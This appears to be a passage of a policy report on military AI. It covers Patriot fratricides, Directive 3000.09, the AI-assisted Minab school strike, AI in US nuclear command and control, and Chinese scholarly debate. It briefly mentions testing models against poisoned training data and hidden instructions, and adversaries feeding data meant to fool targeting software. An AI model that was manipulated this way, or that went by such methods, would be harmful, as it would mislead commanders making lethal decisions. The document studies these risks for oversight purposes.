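The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one. Meanwhile, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed batteries could together have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

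Even a tiny error rate matters on that scale. If the batteries observed friendly aircraft two million times and fired by mistake once per million observations, they would fire on two friendly aircraft. If they also engaged nine real missiles, 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18%, would be wrong. The error rate is invented, but Hawley gives the same proportion, 2 out of 11, for the war. Patriot would have looked almost perfect in a test that measured only the error rate per observation.

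The Board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly and that training exercises had already revealed this. It was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a proper repair. It also found that the air-defence systems shared far less data than people assumed, and that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were much better suited to a mass missile attack than to the war in which it was used. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

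The Army followed some of this advice. It added oversight to firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were still too short and that soldiers left the job before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He judged that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

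*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) looks for the causes much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors typically write it to a fixed specification, and soldiers try it only near the end, when changing the design is expensive. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because running continuously for a long time had made its timing inaccurate. Specialists had already written a correction but did not treat it as urgent, because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. They learned too late that crews were doing so.

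### From Patriot to Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Its stated aim is to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", a term that fits the 2003 shootdowns well. Paul Scharre, who played a leading role in Pentagon policy on autonomous systems from 2008 to 2013, later wrote in a preface to Hawley's paper that the lessons of Patriot were vital. This suggests but does not prove that Patriot influenced the directive.

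Some of the directive's rules apply directly to the F/A-18 case. It requires controls that trained operators can understand, that show the system's status, and that come with clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A Patriot display that met this standard would have made it obvious that a launcher returned to "ready" would fire at once. The directive's testing rules address the finding that crews handled unexpected events badly.

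The central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase sets no minimum, and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". The flexibility is useful in a mass missile attack, when operators who checked every target would let some missiles through. Hawley accepts a high degree of autonomy in that situation. But "appropriate" could be interpreted as loosely as an older rule that required "positive human control". Hawley recalls that the older rule didn't clearly define the term, and that developers could claim to satisfy it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

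The directive also exempts some weapons from its senior review, including supervised systems that defend crewed bases against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify. A weapon much like the one that shot down the Tornado could therefore go without the review, though it would still need testing. The January 2023 revision kept the exemption, created the reviewers' working group and added the department's ethical principles for AI.

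The update that the president ordered in June 2026 was due in September, and it is unclear whether a new text exists. A separate 2026 memorandum speeds up approval of counter-drone weapons, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Under the memorandum, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for any refusal, and legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule is reasonable as long as reviewers notice when a system's use has changed, as it did when Patriot inherited Safeguard's program.

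### Automation bias in experiments

Michael Horowitz, who also co-wrote the study of automated nuclear threats, and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice sometimes from an AI system and sometimes from a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

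If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make matters worse by teaching them just enough to trust the machine. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence about a trained crew in combat. Even expertise may not fully prevent the bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis, concludes from aviation that a system's interface can contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

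The aircraft task is close to a Patriot crew's work, but less close to that of a planner who receives a ranked list of targets with a written argument for each. A planner can check an argument, which may help, but a fluent argument may also be more persuasive than a symbol on a radar screen. An experiment that gave officers real intelligence files, some deliberately out of date, would be more relevant to the Minab strike.

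### Maven and the strike on Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. It classifies targets, recommends weapons and puts together strike plans, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Anthropic's large language model Claude was built into Maven and reportedly ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. People then decided what to hit, so Maven was a decision-support system.

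The school in Minab stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it had been walled off from the base and had separate entrances. Images from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings, and the school also had a website. Two Tomahawk missiles destroyed it, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). United Nations and Iranian officials initially put the death toll at 168 or more, but a UN fact-finding mission later counted 157.

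The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Most public information about the Pentagon's inquiry comes from officials who took part in it and spoke anonymously to reporters. By their account, the military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. Staff entered the site into Maven with the old classification, along with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

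Later reviews did not catch the mistake. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to check each one. Maven condensed into minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken staff hours in earlier wars. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, though they might not have spotted the error if they had.

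The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

### The dispute over AI's part

No published evidence shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over targets. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*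 (2026). Former military officials blamed the people who had let the data become outdated, rather than AI.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to a report by The Next Web (2026), *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

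All of these statements could be true and AI could still have contributed. The officials from the inquiry said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but they did not know why the staff expected this. According to Palantir's description of its responsibilities, flagging such intelligence was the government's job, so each side could have believed the other was checking. Ding describes how military inquiries often clear software because it met its specification, even when the way it was designed and supplied led its users to make mistakes. The British board took a wider view in 2004, when it listed Patriot's classification criteria among the causes even though the computer had applied them correctly.

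Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, according to Defense Department figures cited by Military Times, but no published account suggests that it misread an image of the school. The site had been misclassified before anyone entered it into Maven, and officers working from the same database without AI could have made the same mistake. They would have worked more slowly, though, and someone who spent an hour on the file might have looked at a recent photograph. This is the best argument that AI mattered, and it depends on how planners used the time Maven saved them.

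Maven's records could settle much of this if they show what the system displayed about the site, how highly it ranked it, and whether any reviewer opened the imagery or approved the entry without doing so. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The inquiry had been nearly complete for months when the officials described it in September. The public waited 20 months for a summary after the F/A-18 shootdown, so the delay over Minab is not yet unusual. But in 2004 the two governments had at least acknowledged whose missiles were responsible.

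### Whether the lessons carried over

In the Minab strike, officers had more time than the Patriot crews to question the computer's output. The Tornado appeared to be a missile about to hit the battery, so the crew had a minute to decide. The school had stood in the same place for years, and the hurry came from the plan of attack. Otherwise the failures were much alike. In 2003 the wider air picture did not reach the crew, and in 2026 the analyst's note did not reach the targeting database. In both cases people trusted software to make distinctions it could not make with the information it had.

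Directive 3000.09 did little to apply these lessons to Maven, since it probably does not cover that system. If its testing rules had applied, a safe, inexpensive trial with deliberately outdated entries could have revealed that staff expected warnings the system did not give.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine does cover such programs. A revision approved in April 2026, weeks after the strike, warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking. But the document also plans for a move from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that future wars may require fully autonomous systems. Hawley's research on Patriot found that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems in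 this way.

A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision resulted from several years of work. The Pentagon has not published it, and whether it reflects anything learned in Iran is unclear. In a statement, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. Some targeting experts also want automatic checks against public maps. Either check could plausibly have shown that the target in Minab was a school, which had its own website. But staff who already assumed that Maven checked its data now have more reason to, and will probably look less carefully for the errors it misses.

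The American record also shows that an armed force can lose knowledge it once had. After the 1991 war, the Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews just as it came to rely more on automation. Hegseth cut the civilian-harm teams that had grown under the Biden administration in response to a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten misidentified civilians. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but in a war with Russia or China, an outdated entry could direct missiles at a building that had since become part of the enemy's nuclear command.

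### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States now plans to use autonomous weapons on a much larger scale. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters. The target date for it to begin operating is 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

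The president can create the command under existing law, but the commander needs Senate confirmation, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation, as The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. According to the November memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not act.

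Parts of the plan address old problems with Patriot. The project team is to test a purchasing process that connects operators with developers and manufacturers, which is close to the remedy Ding recommends. The memo also orders work on careers in robotics, and the Army is to add drone and robotics specialists to all applicable units, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). If those specialists stay in their jobs, the Army could avoid the rapid turnover that Hawley blamed for inexperienced Patriot crews.

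The timetable makes this harder. The Army wants to prioritize fielding several kinds of autonomous system, including artillery and combat vehicles, by fiscal 2028, while Hawley thought crews should learn when to trust a machine only gradually, from experience. The milestones Vincent reports cover staffing, legal powers and the choice of a commander, with no deadline for testing. A rival proposal from the Senate Armed Services Committee would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Its operators could then find faults early, but they would be testing weapons their own command was under pressure to field.

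## AI in American nuclear command and control

The United States is replacing much of the equipment through which a president would learn of a nuclear attack and order a response. Many of the old systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) cannot support AI, and their replacement is still at a fairly early stage. The Pentagon therefore has time to decide where AI belongs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The report is based on a workshop the federation held in February 2025 with 30 people from government, universities and think tanks.

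### Present uses and proposals

American nuclear command and control already uses some AI, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Much of it is "classic AI", the workshop report's term for rule-based programs that, for example, combine warning data from several command centres. The armed forces are probably also exploring machine learning. It is unclear whether they are considering generative AI, which produces text and images.

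A few months later, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gave a different account. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. The disagreement is probably over what counts as AI, since Shanahan is worried about newer systems than rule-based ones. But a background paper for the workshop also mentions narrow AI tools, some of them inside NC3, that commands have used for years on intercepted signals and early warning. Those tools are harder to reconcile with his statement.

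*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for SIPRI, contains the most detailed public list of programs. Many of its American entries are possible uses of AI, not confirmed ones. For instance, the US Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center names a very-low-frequency radio receiver, a terminal for bomber crews and the president's voice-conferencing system as places where AI might be useful.

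The table separates reported uses from proposals. It also draws on the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a larger meeting held that February, and on a War on the Rocks interview (2026) with the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp.

| Work | In use or under way | Proposed or possible |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning and signals intelligence | Rule-based programs combine warning data, and narrow AI tools process intercepted signals | Machine learning that finds anomalies in sensor data |
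| Cybersecurity | Work to bring AI into the protection of NC3 | Automatic searches for software vulnerabilities |
| Communications | Not publicly confirmed | Routing messages, verifying senders, keeping links open under attack |
| Maintenance | Drones reportedly inspect the surfaces of B-52 bombers | Predicting faults in NC3 equipment |
| Planning | Not publicly confirmed for nuclear war plans | Drafting and auditing plans and targeting procedures |
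| Decision support | Not publicly confirmed | Advice to the president and commanders |
| Warheads (outside NC3) | Modelling and simulation of the stockpile | Faster design and production |

AI seems to be most common where a mistake would do the least immediate harm. A wrong prediction about wear in a bomber part wastes money and may cancel a flight, but a mechanic can check the prediction. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI being used in the Trident missile, and notes that the Minuteman III missile's guidance does not learn or adapt. The laboratories that maintain the warheads have gone further in adopting AI. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models for work that includes nuclear weapons security.

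### Strategic Command and the joint network

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, called AI "a force multiplier" in an October 2024 speech in which he also asked for research into cascading effects. He argued that American superiority in AI would help to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities and to coordinate with allies. He also warned that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would need strong protection against cyberattack and manipulation.

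In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that his command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (ML is machine learning). The command needed data scientists and computing platforms at several levels of classification to do this. He also spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that most of the adoption was still to come. He said AI would remain subordinate to human authority and repeated the 2022 pledge to keep a human in the loop.

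Cotton's hope of integrating conventional and nuclear forces matches an existing programme, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and headquarters of all the services. A later version adds key allies. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the plan's three pillars as "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is used mainly in the second, where it sorts and analyses incoming data to speed up commanders' decisions. The fourth of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3.

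Connecting conventional and nuclear command networks could help a president a great deal. If a conventional missile hits a radar that also serves nuclear warning, officers at Strategic Command need to know at once what hit it and who fired. With separate networks, they might have to telephone for the answer. But the connection also carries bad data into nuclear command, including the output of AI programs that nobody tested for nuclear use.

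The network also brings together two standards of human involvement. Saalman notes that the United States promises "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgment" over the use of conventional weapons. A program that tracks missile launchers for conventional targeting could meet the looser standard, and its output could then appear on a nuclear commander's screen. GAO recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments in the network and measure their progress, as well as a way to share lessons from experiments. The Pentagon therefore had trouble judging its progress on the conventional part of the network, which comes before the harder nuclear part.

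### How a false report could reach the president

Shanahan's main concern is that AI may create "false confidence" in the information leaders receive. He thinks the danger of giving a machine authority to launch is well understood, and that doing so is fairly easy to prohibit. It is much harder to track small errors as they pass through connected systems, many of them outside NC3.

In one hypothetical example, a nuclear-armed rival is at war with an American ally. An American satellite photographs a convoy of lorries leaving a depot where the rival stores nuclear warheads. The convoy is carrying generators, but image-recognition software labels the lorries as warhead transporters.

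Suppose experience suggests that 20% of convoys from this depot carry warheads, so the odds are 1 to 4, and that the software is four times as likely to apply this label to a real warhead convoy as to an ordinary one. The label then raises the odds to 1 to 1, a 50% chance, which is a good reason to look again.

The joint network sends a drone to look. Its software learned from the same pictures as the satellite's and makes the same mistake. An allied headquarters then sends in a report of its own, which is based on the satellite's label. A data-fusion program, which merges reports into a single picture, treats all three as independent and multiplies the odds by four each time:

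1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

The second and third reports only repeated the first, so the chance is still 50%, not the roughly 94% implied by odds of 16 to 1.

In a hypothetical crisis, a language model condenses several hundred reports into a page for the intelligence staff. One line, "Three sources report the movement of nuclear warheads," accurately summarizes the reports, and an analyst approves it after checking it against them. A general puts it in the morning briefing and adds that the warheads could reach their launchers in four hours. The president could wait or put American bombers on alert, but chooses to destroy the convoy with conventional missiles. The rival's leaders learn that the United States has attacked vehicles from a nuclear depot, and must decide whether their arsenal is next.

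The analyst, the general and the president were all in the loop, and any of them could have stopped the attack, but none of them had seen the photograph. The president had four hours, so the mistake did not depend on the extreme time pressure of a missile warning.

Intelligence services have long known that one report can reach them by several routes and look like several reports, even without software. Shanahan accepts that some effects of AI may differ little from what came before. But AI makes the problem of duplicate reports worse, because many programs may share training data and therefore errors, and because leaders may not know that software shaped what they were told. Shanahan adds that an enemy could cause such errors on purpose by tampering with data or faking audio or video of political and military leaders. Several models working together may also behave in ways that nobody programmed.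 AI agents, which act on their own across different systems, would be even harder to predict.

In 2025, Shanahan considered even the most advanced language models too brittle, skewed and opaque to trust with intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. Models have improved greatly since then, which weakens this part of his case. But a better model might not have saved the convoy, because the summary correctly described the reports the model received.

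He recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In the convoy case, a label saying "drafted with AI" would have made the general a little more careful, but it would not have revealed that three reports were really one. To reveal that, the system would have to record where each report came from and which model produced it. Once nearly every briefing involves AI at some stage, the label will not help readers distinguish one briefing from another.

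Shanahan also wants detailed studies of the ways AI in ordinary military systems could affect nuclear decisions, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and tests by teams playing the enemy. He admits that no current simulation can capture all of NC3 in a real crisis, and that exercises are essential but insufficient. A government that followed all his advice could therefore still measure only part of the danger.

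### The value of time

The best argument for AI in nuclear command is that it could give a president longer to think, because faster analysis of sensor data would shorten the time between a launch and a reliable assessment. Participants at the 2025 workshop discussed this extra time as a key objective.

How much extra time the software gives the president depends on the procedures for using it. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and officers now need six minutes to assess a warning. Software that cuts the assessment to two minutes gives the president four more minutes if the deadline for a decision stays the same. Workshop participants feared that the deadline might move earlier, because fast analysis encourages fast decisions, and a rival that sees American forces reacting sooner may speed up its own reactions.

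They also noted other ways to gain time, some of which may be less risky than AI. Changing doctrine to remove any need to launch on warning, for instance, would save far more than four minutes, though it would have drawbacks, such as losing any missiles that an attack destroyed in their silos. The workshop recommended comparing AI with such alternatives before adopting it.

At the federation's 2026 meeting, a panellist argued that delay is useful because diplomats and officers need time to talk to one another and to their counterparts abroad, which gives a crisis a chance to cool. Cotton wanted to "accelerate" decisions, and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also emphasises speed. The two aims conflict less than they appear to, since a government can speed up analysis without speeding up the decision, though it would need procedures that reserve the saved time for deliberation.

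The meetings also produced a useful way to sort proposals, by whether people have the time and the means to check the AI's output. AI causes less concern when they have both, as they easily do in maintenance. Early warning of a missile attack seems to allow too little time, yet the 2025 workshop listed it among the low-stakes uses, apparently because the present software only combines data streams by fixed rules. A separate memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, puts early warning among the uses with much higher stakes. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support the memo's classification, because the systems that produced them also did little more than collect and pass on data.

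Missile defence could leave even less time. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that the planned Golden Dome system has "an autonomous element". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he hoped an interceptor in space could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. No president could take part in a decision that fast, and ground radars would probably not yet have detected the missile. The interceptor would not be a nuclear weapon, so the pledges on nuclear use would not apply to it. But if it mistakenly shot down a rival's test missile or research rocket during a crisis, the rival might think an attack had begun.

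Scharre and Depp are less worried about the pace of adoption. In June 2026 they said that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work on cybersecurity for NC3 continued. The department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is consistent with the workshop's view that people in nuclear command avoid risks and that old equipment slows them down. It is good evidence that the United States is not hurrying to automate its nuclear forces.

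Leaving nuclear uses of AI until later is less reassuring about the danger Shanahan describes. He expects AI to influence nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear command system, through planning and intelligence analysis, and the Pentagon has already used AI for both in the war with Iran. Every program in the convoy case could belong to a conventional command. The delay may even make this danger harder to see, if officials conclude that there is nothing nuclear to review yet.

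### Section 1638 and later bills

Congress addressed AI in nuclear command and control in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the act as enacted in its entry *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*. The section begins with Congress's opinion that AI has useful applications, such as modelling how nuclear weapons function, but needs particular care so that it does not put the country's most critical strategic assets at greater risk.

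The section then states a policy, that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three ways in which AI might do so:

1. by affecting how weapons systems function;
2. by affecting how forces check that messages from command authorities are genuine;
3. by weakening the principle that people must take "positive human actions" to execute the president's decisions on nuclear use.

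The second and third points mainly protect orders from the president. The policy would clearly apply if software accepted a faked launch order as genuine or launched a missile without a crew. It offers much less protection for information sent up the chain of command. The false report about the convoy did not affect any weapon, order or launch crew, so section 1638 would hardly apply unless someone read "nuclear safeguards" very broadly.

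The policy also does not say which programs count as AI, how many human actions are enough or how much added risk would "compromise" a safeguard. It uses "should" and assigns no office to check compliance. A statement of policy cannot ensure that AI will strengthen human decision-making, although *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, says the measure "ensures" this. Encode also understands the policy to allow AI in early warning and strategic communications, which are parts of NC3 where a false picture of events could originate.

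The next year's act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, added little on this point. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reviews its nuclear provisions, which cover missiles, bombers and new warheads, and mentions none on AI in NC3. Among the act's general AI measures, Section 1535 creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon, according to LawAI, a group that studies AI law. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* adds that the department must write a policy framework for evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks. Officials could apply this framework to NC3.

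The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of a bill for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The 2027 provision would be firmer than section 1638 because it would specify what the armed forces may not do. It would appear to rule out the automatic mode of the "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed.

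The ban would not cover the choice of nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a separate bill that would prohibit AI in targeting too. Targeting matters because a president chooses from options that planners have prepared. If software put a command bunker on a list of ordinary military targets, a president might order what looked like a limited strike and hit the rival's leadership.

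The Senate committee's bill would also require autonomous and AI systems to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon to collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NORAD had no such record for its own computers before the false alarms of June 1980. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the House committee's version also includes a reporting programme for AI incidents, as well as a framework for putting AI models into service faster. The Senate committee likewise urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

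Neither version is law yet. The full House and the Senate committee had approved their texts by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that on 17 November, after elections that gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January, Congress still had to negotiate a final text, whose prospects were uncertain.

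### Judging a proposal

Suppose a company offers Strategic Command a program that ranks missile warnings by how likely they are to be real. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no process or metrics for deciding whether such a program is good enough, and no guidance for comparing it with a simpler upgrade or a change in procedure. The workshop was unclassified, so secret rules might have existed, but its participants included people from the executive branch and Congress.

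Participants at the 2026 meeting, which more than 60 people attended, found that testing still lagged behind the development of new uses. AI models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at similar ones, so a general certificate of quality is weak evidence of how a model would perform in a warning centre. Participants favoured repeatedly testing the software together with the people who would use it. They also said that policymakers often don't know current models well enough to write precise rules, and that AI developers often don't know how nuclear forces operate in a crisis.

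The meeting's report warns about "function creep", the gradual move of a tool from harmless to dangerous work. A program might at first predict which radars need repair. Officers might later use its reliability scores to decide which radar to trust during an alarm. The software would be the same, but a mistake in it would now affect nuclear warning. The report recommends a new review, new tests and new permission for any such move. Patriot's inherited automatic mode would have been a candidate for such a review.

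The federation's memo on a risk-assessment framework, by a fellow in its programme for new policy ideas, is the most concrete proposal. It would have officials run three kinds of test:

- how often a model invents false information, measured on realistic and if necessary secret data;
- how well operators supervise it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure;
- how the model and its operators cope with attacks such as poisoned training data or hidden instructions.

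The second test is the most likely to expose automation bias, and an armed force could start on it cheaply. It could give officers a mix of real past alarms and invented ones, make the software wrong about some of them, and count how often the officers notice the errors. The memo does not set a pass mark, which would be a political choice because it depends on how a government weighs a false alarm against a missed attack.

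Under the memo's plan, Strategic Command, two Pentagon policy offices, the nuclear weapons agency and the research agency DARPA would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. These bodies have the necessary knowledge, but Strategic Command would be helping to judge software it wants. The Pentagon's director of operational testing, who is independent of the commands, has no part in the plan. The Senate committee's bill would give the director's office the job of checking AI and autonomous systems, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

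Congress has recently made the head of one of the two policy offices, an assistant secretary, the Pentagon's central policy official for nuclear weapons, and the Senate confirmed Robert Kadlec in the post in December 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. Congress now has an obvious person to ask about a framework. Kadlec made his career in health and biosecurity, so he will depend on others for the technical detail.

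It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since carried out an official risk assessment of AI in NC3, though it may have done so in secret. In October 2024, a presidential memorandum directed the Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute to test AI models for nuclear risks, but mainly for whether they could help someone build or use a nuclear or radiological weapon. A model that refuses to explain bomb design could pass such a test and still write misleading summaries for a general.

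The Pentagon is also conducting a "nuclear strategy review" in place of a formal Nuclear Posture Review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). Press reports in August said the review covers the size of nuclear strikes and options for a regional war. The public 2022 posture review included the promise to keep a human in the loop. If the new review remains secret, other governments will have one less official document explaining how the United States intends to keep that promise.

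## China's published debate on military AI

Foreign governments can learn a lot about American nuclear command from hearings, budgets and audits, but China publishes very little such material. Its white papers give principles, such as promises never to use nuclear weapons first and to keep the arsenal at the "minimum level required for national security". Most details come from outside researchers. Saalman's survey for SIPRI cites an American study that places nuclear authority with the Central Military Commission, which runs China's armed forces. In a nuclear war, the commission would probably send orders straight to missile units, bypassing the joint headquarters that direct conventional campaigns.

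Chinese academics and military researchers are more forthcoming about how AI could affect nuclear war, and their writing is the best public evidence of what people in China understand about it.

### Hopes and fears

In a 2018 report, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing gave several reasons for optimism. They argued that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when nuclear-armed states distrust one another and have to guess at each other's intentions. For example, a government that feared a bomber attack might be reassured if software analysis of satellite pictures showed the bombers still parked. AI could also help inspectors verify disarmament. Chen and Zhu thought that the instability AI causes was partly a technical problem with technical remedies, such as stronger missile silos.

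In 2022, Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University also argued that AI could lower nuclear risk. He expected it to make checks on nuclear arsenals more efficient and early warning more reliable, which would reduce misjudgment. He also hoped for better autonomous platforms to deliver nuclear weapons, but American officials have long worried that Russia's Poseidon, a weapon of this type, could cause an accident.

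Chen and Zhu also recognized that pictures good enough to reassure a government are good enough to guide a missile, which is the main difficulty with their argument about reconnaissance. They wrote that AI could undermine deterrence by making retaliation less credible, even if retaliation remained possible. They said that American work on tracking mobile missile launchers had already increased concern in China and Russia. If uncrewed weapons then made an attack less risky for the attacker, leaders would come under greater pressure to strike first. States might instead build more dangerous weapons to restore deterrence, and the resulting arms race could push them into fielding unsafe AI. Chen and Zhu explained step by step how the harm would arise, which none of the official pledges does.

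They advised the threatened state to attack the enemy's sensors, use AI to generate data that fools the enemy's software, or hide its forces through deception. They admitted that this could make matters worse. A state that loses its sensors in a crisis may think an attack has begun, and one that cannot tell real missiles from fakes may misjudge what its rival is doing. Leaders might have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

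The arms race in this account resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss a similar race to build AI that matches competent people at every mental task. They argue that racing is not the only sensible choice, because a state can influence whether its rival races. This argument has some force here too, but a government would find it hard to reassure a rival about tracking programs that it keeps secret.

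Other Chinese experts worry that AI will speed up escalation, help more countries acquire nuclear weapons and lead to the weapons' misuse. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance, warned in 2025 that leaders could doubt their nuclear control systems in an emergency because the AI in them is opaque. Opacity also makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a mistake. If a program wrongly identifies a target and an officer approves the strike, the officer can blame the software, while its developers can point out that a person made the decision.

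Chinese researchers agree less on the remedy. In *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* (2023), Zhu and Feng, both at Tsinghua, and their colleagues compare three approaches to governing military AI: borrowing from arms control, banning lethal autonomous weapons, and regulating how the technology develops. They conclude that none will dominate in the short term. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), Su and Jia argue that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can mislead. In their view, AI differs from nuclear technology in its properties and effects, and comparing today's competition with the Cold War leaves out every country except China and the United States.

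### How official the writing is

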